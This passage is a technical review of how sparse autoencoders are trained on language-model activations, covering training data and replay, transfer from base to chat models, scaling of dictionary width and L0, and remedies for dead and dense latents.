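These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison between two SAEs both trained on 500 million activations. Even with the same data, many latents change with the random seed. The runs here probably started from the same random weights, since two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same latent index in both SAEs. Shared starting weights would make the SAEs agree more than independent runs would.

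It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed, but with a fixed batch size these cannot both be true. If the SAEs with less data trained for fewer steps, replaying activations might remove part of the difference. Comparing replayed and fresh training latent by latent, with equal numbers of steps, would settle this.

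Choosing activations for variety has had mixed results compared with choosing them at random. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks an activation far from those already chosen. It raised automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. It also tends to pick long vectors. The 5 million activations it selected for Gemma-2-2B were on average 29% longer than those in the full data.

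### Rare features in a replayed buffer

Replay cannot teach an SAE about a feature that is missing from the buffer. If a feature occurs on a share p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the probability that it never appears among U activations is

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU).

The table gives this probability for two buffers from Koriagin and colleagues' largest budget and for training without repetition.

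| Feature occurs once in | 20 million activations | 160 million activations | 1.28 billion activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 13.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 100 million tokens | 81.9% | 20.2% | almost 0% |
| 1 billion tokens | 98.0% | 85.2% | 27.8% |

The real probabilities of missing a feature are higher, because features occur in clusters. If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens on average, but always 20 times in the same document, a buffer of 20 million tokens built from whole documents misses it about 90% of the time instead of 13.5%. Keeping only a few tokens from each document would reduce this problem, but the language model would have to process more text to fill the buffer.

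Variance explained barely reflects these losses, because a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average error. The losses matter little for a dictionary with 16,000 latents, which is too small to represent such rare features, but they matter more for dictionaries with millions of latents, which are trained partly to find them. Koriagin and colleagues tested dictionaries with at most 128,000 latents, so their results do not show that replay is safe for dictionaries with millions.

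### Position in the text and context length

The buffer should also contain tokens from the positions at which researchers will use the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error rises after the first tokens for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. It flattens more gradually for the residual stream than for attention outputs, while for MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly. They suggest that much of what MLPs compute involves short phrases and therefore needs little context.

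Short test passages can therefore make residual stream SAEs look too good as well. He and colleagues trained SAEs on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the error at layer 15 was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The increase seemed to level off by the end. This is a mild deterioration, but the test covers only a small part of the 128,000 tokens that Llama-3.1-8B can accept.

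### Which text to use

Large projects usually try to match the text the language model was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues and the Qwen Team, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), had access to their companies' training data. Outside researchers have to use public collections. He and colleagues sampled SlimPajama, which includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and kept the original proportions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, partly so that others could reproduce the work.

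An SAE can work less well on text that was rare in its training data. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile. Their SAEs did best on automatically generated mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They think the mathematics was easy because it is formulaic, and Europarl was hard because the training text was mostly English. But Europarl may also be harder to reconstruct for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and retraining with more multilingual text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

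### From base models to chat models

Most SAEs are for base models, which have learned only to predict text, but people mostly use chat models, which are base models trained further on conversations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether one SAE works for both. They trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of the base and chat versions of several models, then swapped the SAEs between the two versions.

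On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE gave a delta loss of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model. The gap in explained variance was larger (61% versus 69%), even though the base SAE used more latents. The chat SAE worked less well on the base model, raising the delta loss from 0.12 to 0.28. Results were similar for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

However, the SAEs failed on the very long vectors at the start of a text and at some line breaks. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. The SAEs also failed to transfer between the two versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights were unusually different.

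Brief further training fixed the problem with long vectors. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million activations from the chat model. It then matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million activations, with a lower L0 and with the long vectors included. They did not check whether the further-trained SAE's latents were equally interpretable.

For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on the base model preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model, but had a clearly higher FVU. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token predictions. If so, delta loss makes base-model SAEs look better suited to studying what chat training changed than they are.

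The last layer is another exception. He et al. found that their base-model SAEs worked on conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every other layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. This makes sense if the last layer mainly represents the model's output, which chat training directly changes.

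An SAE can have a lower delta loss on the chat model without fitting it better. One of He and colleagues' layer 15 SAEs had a delta loss of 0.162 on the base model with ordinary text, but 0.090 on the chat model with conversations. They attribute the difference to the conversations, on which the model's predictions are less sensitive to errors. Lieberum and colleagues even found that inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on user prompts. Their explanation is that chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write, so its predictions there are already poor.

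Researchers now study chat models with SAEs trained on either the base model or the chat model itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it unchanged to conversations with later versions. Using the same latents for every version makes the versions easier to compare. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* instead trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models, but with ordinary web text.

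The choice of text matters for chat models as well. Kissane and colleagues trained base and chat SAEs on the Pile and found that both reconstructed Mistral's answers to instructions less well than passages from the Pile. For the earlier Gemma chat SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues placed the usual conversation markers around ordinary documents, which imitates the format of a chat but not its content.

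For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections and had each chat model write its own responses. They then continued training the finished base SAEs on these conversations, so the SAEs learned from the kind of text the chat model produces. Starting from the base SAEs made training faster and L0 more stable, and it allows direct comparisons between the latents of the two versions. It may also keep the new SAEs close to the base model's latents, in which case they could miss features that only the chat model has.

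## Choosing dictionary width, sparsity and training length as the model grows

Besides the data, anyone training an SAE has to choose the dictionary width, L0 and the number of training tokens. These choices depend on each other, since a wider dictionary needs longer training and extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. Published results give fairly good rules for lowering reconstruction error, but much weaker guidance on which settings recover a model's features.

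### How error falls with width and L0

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With m latents, of which k are active per token, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term is proportional to m raised to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), so it shrinks as the dictionary widens. The exponent is −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so extra latents help more at higher k. The second term does not depend on the width, so it sets a floor. The table gives values calculated from the formula.

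| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times as wide lowers the error by 0.12. Quadrupling k lowers it by 0.08 with no extra latents. Public SAEs for a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, also had lower error at a higher L0. At layer 6, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 22.6% at an L0 of 38 and 18.6% at an L0 of 76, both for SAEs with about 16,000 latents.

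The formula describes SAEs trained until they stop improving, and Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE that far. The formula also holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the trends began to bend at about k = 256, a third of the model's 768 dimensions.

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor on the error, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. They suspect that activations mix more and less structured parts. As width grew, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04 on 768-dimensional random noise, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 Small's activations. If part of an activation resembles noise, the error on that part falls so slowly that it looks constant over any practical range of widths.

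### Larger models need more latents

To isolate the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. At k = 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 32 times as many latents if that part scales as width to the power −0.20, but about 100 times as many if the exponent is −0.15.

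The reason is less clear. A larger model may represent more features in total, which would need a wider dictionary, and it may also use more features at each token, which would need a higher k. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because k stayed at 32 for every model.

The formula also comes from a single depth, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar law to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public residual stream SAEs. Extra latents helped most at the first layers and least around the middle. The benefit then rose to a second peak near five sixths of the depth, where the fitted exponent was within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value. An SAE at the middle layer, a common choice, may therefore gain less from extra width than the GPT-4 results suggest.

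Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations at each layer. An SAE builds its reconstruction from straight directions, so it needs many of them to follow a curved surface. In a test with 150 artificial surfaces, the number of local dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as width increased, while curvature mainly determined the error that remained at the largest width. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers.

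For most layers, these fits use SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to distinguish a floor from slow improvement. The training budget also varied with width, so part of the measured effect could come from training length.

### Where the extra latents go

A wider SAE can reach a lower error without finding more features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied features that need several dimensions, such as a concept whose values lie on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its error on the circle by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc. If the circle is common in the data, this may lower the average error more than learning a rare new feature would.

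Their model assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a feature with j latents is proportional to j^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

m^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only about fivefold. In one simulation where only the most common feature had several dimensions, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

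Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in language models, but most of their evidence suggests it doesn't. When they varied an artificial feature's strength as well as its position, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained nothing from more. Covering a circle with many latents should also produce many nearly parallel decoder directions, but they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

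Their estimate of α, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, should be negative by their own definition. They measured how quickly firing frequency declines from the most common latents to rarer ones and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They define the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be negative, which puts these SAEs in the harmless case. The slopes are still weak evidence for this, because covering one feature with many similar latents would itself flatten the slope.

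### The cost of a million latents

The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every combination of a latent and a dimension. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, and its widest public SAEs have 2²⁰ latents, so each contains about

2 × 3,584 × 1,048,576 ≈ 7.5 billion parameters.

An SAE for one layer is therefore almost as large as the nine-billion-parameter model. The public suite has residual stream SAEs of this width at three layers, and these three SAEs have 22.5 billion parameters in total.

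At four bytes per number, the weights of one such SAE take up 30 GB. Training also stores a gradient and Adam's two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 120 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100 GPU. Each training step involves six multiplications with matrices of this size. If the software treats every latent as active, these take about 45 billion operations per token, compared with about 18 billion for running the whole language model.

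An SAE's parameter count depends on the width of the residual stream more than on the model's total size. A standard transformer block with n dimensions has about 12n² weights, and an SAE with an expansion factor of 16 has 32n². One such SAE per layer therefore adds up to two to three times as many parameters as the model has, whether the model is small or large. *Qwen-Scope* uses this expansion factor for all its ordinary models, and the ratio is 2.2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The SAEs' total parameter count grows faster than the model's only if larger models need larger expansion factors, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest they may.

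A model can also grow without widening its residual stream. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. It has 35 billion parameters, but its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. An SAE with 32,000 latents is therefore the same size for both. The Qwen Team also trained SAEs with 128,000 latents for its mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer detail.

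### Many chips, few seeds

The widest SAEs have to be split across chips. Gao and colleagues divided the latents of their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts. With TopK, the chips must compare their largest values at every step to find the k largest overall. To limit communication between chips, each one sends at most twice its expected share of candidates. JumpReLU needs no such comparison because each latent has its own threshold, but the chips still have to add up their parts of the reconstruction.

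Sparse kernels, routines that skip the inactive latents, reduce the computation. The encoder still has to calculate a value for every latent to determine which are active. The other five large multiplications need only the active latents, so the saving can approach a factor of six. In the million-latent example, that would cut 45 billion operations per token to about 7.5 billion. Gao and colleagues report that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest widths.

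Even with these savings, large projects rarely have the compute to repeat a run. At the layers where McDougall and colleagues trained the most SAEs, they used additional random seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in each group. Many latents change from seed to seed, so users of the largest SAEs often cannot check whether a latent they rely on would appear with a different seed.

### How long to train

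Templeton and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between width and training steps for SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps. Minimising the loss this way does not guarantee useful latents, and only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in their widest SAE were alive.

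Gao and colleagues have a more basic objection to choosing the width by loss. A language model is used for its predictions, so a lower loss is a real improvement, but an SAE is used for its latents, and a wider SAE can reach a lower error simply because it has more directions to choose from. They recommend training for longer than the compute-optimal rule suggests, though not necessarily until the error stops falling.

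They found that the number of tokens needed to reach that point grows with dictionary width m, roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. So on GPT-4, an SAE 16 times as wide needs about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute. Even with the extra tokens, at a fixed k its average latent fires only 38% as many times over the whole of training. This trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

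An SAE can miss features if training stops too early. Gao and colleagues tested their 16-million-latent SAE on 61 classification tasks, such as detecting a text's sentiment or language. Latents that matched these concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

Short runs can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared two ways of scaling an SAE's input. In one test, longer training shrank the difference in reconstruction from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so most of the apparent advantage was faster learning.

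### Learning rate and warm-up

Wider SAEs need smaller learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converges scales as 1/√m, where m is the SAE's width, so an SAE 64 times as wide needs a rate an eighth as large. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. In GPT-2 Small, the layer and site changed the best rate by no more than a factor of two.

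Large projects often ignore the rule for width. McDougall and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for dictionaries from 16,000 to a million latents, and He and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁴ for both 32,000 and 128,000. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the projects scale activations differently. A single rate is safe if it is low enough for the widest dictionary, but narrower dictionaries may then learn more slowly than they could.

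McDougall and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and He and colleagues do so over the first 10,000. He and colleagues also lower it to zero over the last 20% of training and say this helped significantly. Gao and colleagues tried several such schedules and found no consistent benefit. But they were measuring how many tokens an SAE needs to converge, and a falling rate may help more in a run that ends before convergence.

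### What a wrong L0 does

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active latents, has a right value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, because fewer active latents give simpler descriptions and more give better reconstructions.

Suppose feature B occurs in 20% of all inputs, but in 60% of those that contain feature A. Both features have size 1 and perpendicular directions a and b, and the SAE's L0 is so low that only the latent for A can fire. The decoder bias adds 0.2b to every reconstruction, which leaves an average of 0.4b missing when A is present. If the latent points along a + 0.4b instead of a, the average squared error on inputs with A falls from 0.40 to 0.24. If B occurred in only 5% of the inputs with A, the best latent would contain −0.15b.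 A low L0 therefore makes a latent include positive amounts of features that tend to occur with its own feature, and negative amounts of features that tend not to.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. They gave one SAE the true directions and trained another normally, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. They also proved that below the right L0, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them wherever it starts. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their error at equal sparsity, which at a low L0 would rank a correct SAE below an incorrect one.

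Too high an L0 also led to mixed latents, but many others stayed correct. When L0 was too low, every latent was affected.

For real models, nobody knows the right L0, so they propose an indirect test. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions overlap more. The test is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j.

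In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this test.

The test is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c hardly changed over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely. The test also requires training several SAEs at different sparsity levels, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

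Raising L0 seems to do little harm to interpretability. McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction on Gemma 3 1B without much effect on automated interpretability scores. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that a higher k made latents harder to describe by simple token patterns, but improved their match with known concepts up to a point. The practical drawback of raising L0 from 50 to 200 is that someone inspecting a token has 200 latents to consider instead of 50.

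### Reaching the intended L0

TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly. With the usual JumpReLU penalty, L0 depends on the weight λ, and finding the right λ can take several runs. McDougall and colleagues avoid this search by penalising the distance from a target T:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/T)(L0(x) − T)²,

where L0(x) is the number of latents active at a token. The penalty pushes the count down when it is above the target and up when it is below.

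McDougall and colleagues say that at twice the target, this gives roughly the same gradient as a plain penalty of λ per active latent. The formula as printed gives a gradient four times as large, so anyone who copies it may need a smaller λ. If the square applies to each token separately, as the formula implies, its average equals the squared distance of the mean L0 from T plus the variance of L0, so it also penalises differences in L0 between tokens. That works against an advantage of JumpReLU, which lets complicated tokens use more latents than simple ones.

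It seems safer to start with an L0 above the target and lower it during training. In the artificial data with 11 active features, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct directions, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. The schedule used by He and colleagues starts with k equal to the number of dimensions and lowers it over the first 10% of training. McDougall and colleagues raise λ from zero over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activations, which also lets SAEs begin with many active latents.

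### Splitting, absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

An SAE merges features that occur together if its dictionary is too narrow or its L0 is too low. But widening the dictionary can cause feature splitting, where the SAE may have latents for dogs, cats and horses but none for animals in general. It can also cause absorption, where the animal latent exists but doesn't activate on dogs.

Absorption lets a sparse autoencoder reconstruct some tokens with fewer active latents. Suppose the direction for animals is (1, 0) and the direction for dogs is (0, 1). The token "cat" has the activation (1, 0) and "dog" has (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, "dog" needs two active latents. If the dog latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can by itself reconstruct "dog", and the animal latent stays inactive. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has a lower L0. In the second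 solution, using the animal latent to find animals misses every dog.

Matryoshka training counters this by making smaller parts of the dictionary work without the rest. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents only, the reconstruction loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖².

Suppose the smallest group contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent doesn't fire on "dog", this group's squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Training therefore rewards the animal latent for firing on dogs as well. But "dog" then uses two latents again, which leaves fewer for other content at the same L0.

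A weakness of Matryoshka training is that its smallest groups are themselves narrow dictionaries and may merge features that occur together. Results on synthetic data were mixed. McDougall and colleagues used it for their Gemma 3 SAEs, but list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

Wider dictionaries split existing latents, but they also learn new features, as He et al. found when they compared SAEs of different widths on Llama-3.1-8B. The best width therefore depends on the purpose. A narrow dictionary, or the first groups of a Matryoshka SAE, should suit a search for broad concepts, while finding rare and specific ones requires a wide dictionary and enough data to train it.

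### Recipes in use

The table compares four recipes, including OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A dash means the paper's training section gives no number.

| SAEs | Model size | Site | Latents | L0 | Tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | 8 billion | residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 | – | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
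| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | undisclosed | residual stream, middle layer | 2.1 million | 64 | 136 billion | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | 270 million to 27 billion | residual stream, attention heads, MLP output, transcoder | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | – | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | 1.7 to 35 billion | residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | – | – |

OpenAI trained its GPT-4o SAE on 136 billion tokens, more than three times the 40 billion it used for its GPT-4 SAE in 2024, even though the GPT-4o SAE has only an eighth as many latents. By the m^0.65 rule, the GPT-4 SAE would have needed about four times as many tokens as the GPT-4o SAE. The GPT-4o SAE's latents are therefore much more likely to be fully trained, although the underlying language models differ.

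L0 hardly changes with model size in any of these projects. McDougall and colleagues used the same L0 targets for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team used 50 or 100 throughout. Fixed targets make SAEs easier to compare, but they may not suit large models. All these targets are below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for models with one to two billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models are harder to reconstruct at a fixed k. Repeating the decoder similarity test on models of several sizes would show whether L0 should grow with the model.

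## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

Width, L0 and training length all affect how often each latent fires. According to Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, most latents in a good SAE fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Dead latents never fire, so they waste memory and compute. Dense latents fire on more than about 10% of tokens and are often hard to interpret. Avoiding both is difficult because a weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones.

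### How a latent dies

Let eᵢ be a latent's encoder direction, dᵢ its decoder direction and fᵢ its value. For the reconstruction error L = ‖x − x̂‖², the gradients are

∂L/∂eᵢ = (∂L/∂fᵢ) x if the latent is active, and 0 otherwise

∂L/∂dᵢ = −2fᵢ(x − x̂).

A latent receives no gradient from tokens on which it does not fire, so a latent that fires on no token in the data gets no training signal that could revive it. It can still revive by accident, for example if the competing latents in a TopK SAE become weaker.

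The Adam optimiser can make dead latents more common, because its momentum keeps moving a latent's weights for several batches after the latent last fired. If the last gradient lowered the latent's value, the value keeps falling, and no new gradient corrects this. McDougall and colleagues turn momentum off by setting Adam's β1 to zero. This stops the movement between firings, but Adam still takes oversized steps on latents that rarely fire. SparseAdam avoids both problems.

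Gao and colleagues found little benefit from tuning Adam's averaging constants, perhaps because they used batches of 131,072 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire at least once in about 73% of such batches, but in only 4% of batches of 4,096 tokens.

### Width and sparsity

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different widths on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. In these SAEs, the problem of dead latents grew quickly with width.

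| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest SAE had over four times as many live latents as the next widest, but it had eight times as many latents in total.

Sparsity affects the share of dead latents too. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also varied width and L0 for SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their results.

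| L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The average latent fires less often in a wider or sparser SAE, but this seems to explain only part of the difference in the dead share. On the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, the average latent always fires on one token in 512, yet the dead share falls from 27.0% to 0.4% as L0 rises. One possible reason is that a few strong latents can fill most of the k places when k is small.

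Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small fit this pattern. About 20% of latents were dead at the first layer, where L0 was 12, and none were dead from layer 6 onwards, where L0 was 50 or more.

### When a silent latent is only rare

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens are sampled. Over 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing, and one that fires once in 100 million has a 90% chance. Some of the "dead" latents in the widest Claude SAE may therefore just fire rarely, although the average latent there would fire up to about 90 times in 10 million tokens.

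The threshold also affects training, because some remedies change every latent that counts as dead. If the threshold is too short, these remedies can pull a working latent away from a rare feature. The same threshold in tokens can also span very different numbers of training steps, depending on batch size. Ten million tokens is about 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens, but only 76 of the batches Gao and colleagues used.

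### Resampling and ghost gradients

The earliest remedy, resampling, gives dead latents new weights at a few points during training. Bricken and colleagues pointed each dead latent towards an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. Bloom found resampling slow because, when many latents are dead, the loss jumps after each round and takes time to settle, a little like restarting training. Bloom resampled the earlier, wider SAEs three times.

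Ghost gradients, which Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton introduced in January 2024, revive dead latents continuously by adding a loss term that trains them to reconstruct the live latents' reconstruction error. ReLU gives dead latents no gradient, so the extra term uses the exponential of the latent's input instead. At an input of −2, ReLU has a slope of zero, while the exponential has a slope of 0.14, so training can raise the input until the latent fires again.

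This also explains the bug in Bloom's code, which applied ReLU before the exponential, so the slope for negative inputs was zero again. The decoder directions of dead latents still received updates, but the encoder, which determines whether a latent fires, did not. With the bug fixed, ghost gradients reduced the number of dead latents.

### Keeping latents alive from the start

Most recent recipes try to prevent latents from dying. One common step is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Suppose a latent has value v and a decoder direction d of length 1. If its encoder direction is also d, adding vd to the reconstruction lowers the squared error by v². If the encoder direction is random and d is nearly perpendicular to the input, adding vd raises the error by about v². Training then immediately lowers the latent's value, which can kill it. The two matrices are free to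 differ once training begins.

He et al. did not use this initialization for their transcoders, because a transcoder's input and output have different distributions. One alternative is to initialize the transcoder's latents from the MLP's neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

Another step is to begin training with little pressure towards sparsity, for example by gradually raising the L1 penalty in SAEs that use one. Gao and colleagues did this instead of resampling over the first 5% of training for their comparison SAEs on GPT-4, following Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). These SAEs generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones, so the older designs can also avoid dead latents.

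McDougall and colleagues raise the sparsity weight from zero and start their JumpReLU thresholds at 0.001. After they scale the activations, a latent with a random direction in a few thousand dimensions typically has a pre-activation of about 0.02 or −0.02. So nearly half the latents should fire at the first step, and almost all should get gradients early in training.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to raise during training, so He and colleagues lower k instead, which they call K-annealing. With k fixed at 50, they found that some latents did not fire until halfway through training. When k starts at 4,096, the average latent in a dictionary of 32,768 fires on one token in eight at first, and on one in 655 once k has fallen to 50.

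### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss is similar to ghost gradients but simpler. After the normal reconstruction, it takes the dead latents with the largest values and uses them to reconstruct the remaining error:

r = x − x̂

r̂ = Df_dead

L_total = ‖r‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²,

where f_dead keeps the k_aux largest values among the dead latents and sets all others to zero. Dead latents compete only with each other in this term, so some of them always get a gradient. The usual settings are α = 1/32, k_aux = 512 and a threshold of 10 million tokens. More generally, Gao and colleagues choose a power of two close to half the number of dimensions for k_aux. They say results are not very sensitive to either α or k_aux. The loss adds about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already calculated the values of all latents.

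In their tests on GPT-2 Small with two million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. The auxiliary loss and the transposed initialization together accounted for most of the improvement. With both, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest GPT-4 SAE were dead. In Templeton and colleagues' SAE with four million latents, 35% were dead, though the language models and training set-ups also differed.

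### Do revived latents help?

He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs without the auxiliary loss because dead latents were "rarely an issue". Wang and colleagues later examined the same suite and found many dead latents at every attention output and at the last two MLP outputs. Both descriptions can be right, since Llama Scope also covers the residual stream and all the other MLP outputs. Keeping the dictionaries to at most 131,072 latents probably helps limit dead latents, as does K-annealing. An SAE with 16 million latents may still need the auxiliary loss, even though Llama Scope didn't need it at most sites.

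Wang and colleagues also argue that latents revived by the auxiliary loss contribute little to reconstruction. The table shows the effect of reviving them in attention-output SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Layer and k | Live latents without the loss | Live latents with it | Error without | Error with | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, k = 50 | 6,932 | 32,670 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 9.3% |
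| Layer 15, k = 40 | 12,373 | 32,731 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 5.5% |
| Layer 15, k = 50 | 16,624 | 32,713 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 3.4% |
| Layer 15, k = 70 | 23,913 | 32,653 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.8% |

Like these reductions, the gains from ordinary widening are small. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, doubling the number of latents from about 16,600 at k = 50 lowers the error by about 7%. In the third row, the auxiliary loss nearly doubled the number of live latents and lowered the error by 3.4%, about half as much. The comparison is rough because the formula describes a different model and site, but it suggests that revived latents still help, though they lower the error less than ordinary ones.

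Reconstruction error also gives little information about rare features. Wang and colleagues rated the interpretability of SAEs trained with their own initialisation, but not of latents revived by the auxiliary loss. Comparing revived latents with those that never died would be more informative than the overall error.

### Why some latents fire all the time

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more dense latents than Gated SAEs, an earlier design that still uses an L1 penalty. L0 is the sum of all latents' firing frequencies, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. Neither TopK nor the usual JumpReLU penalty discourages large activations, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens can fire strongly without any added penalty.

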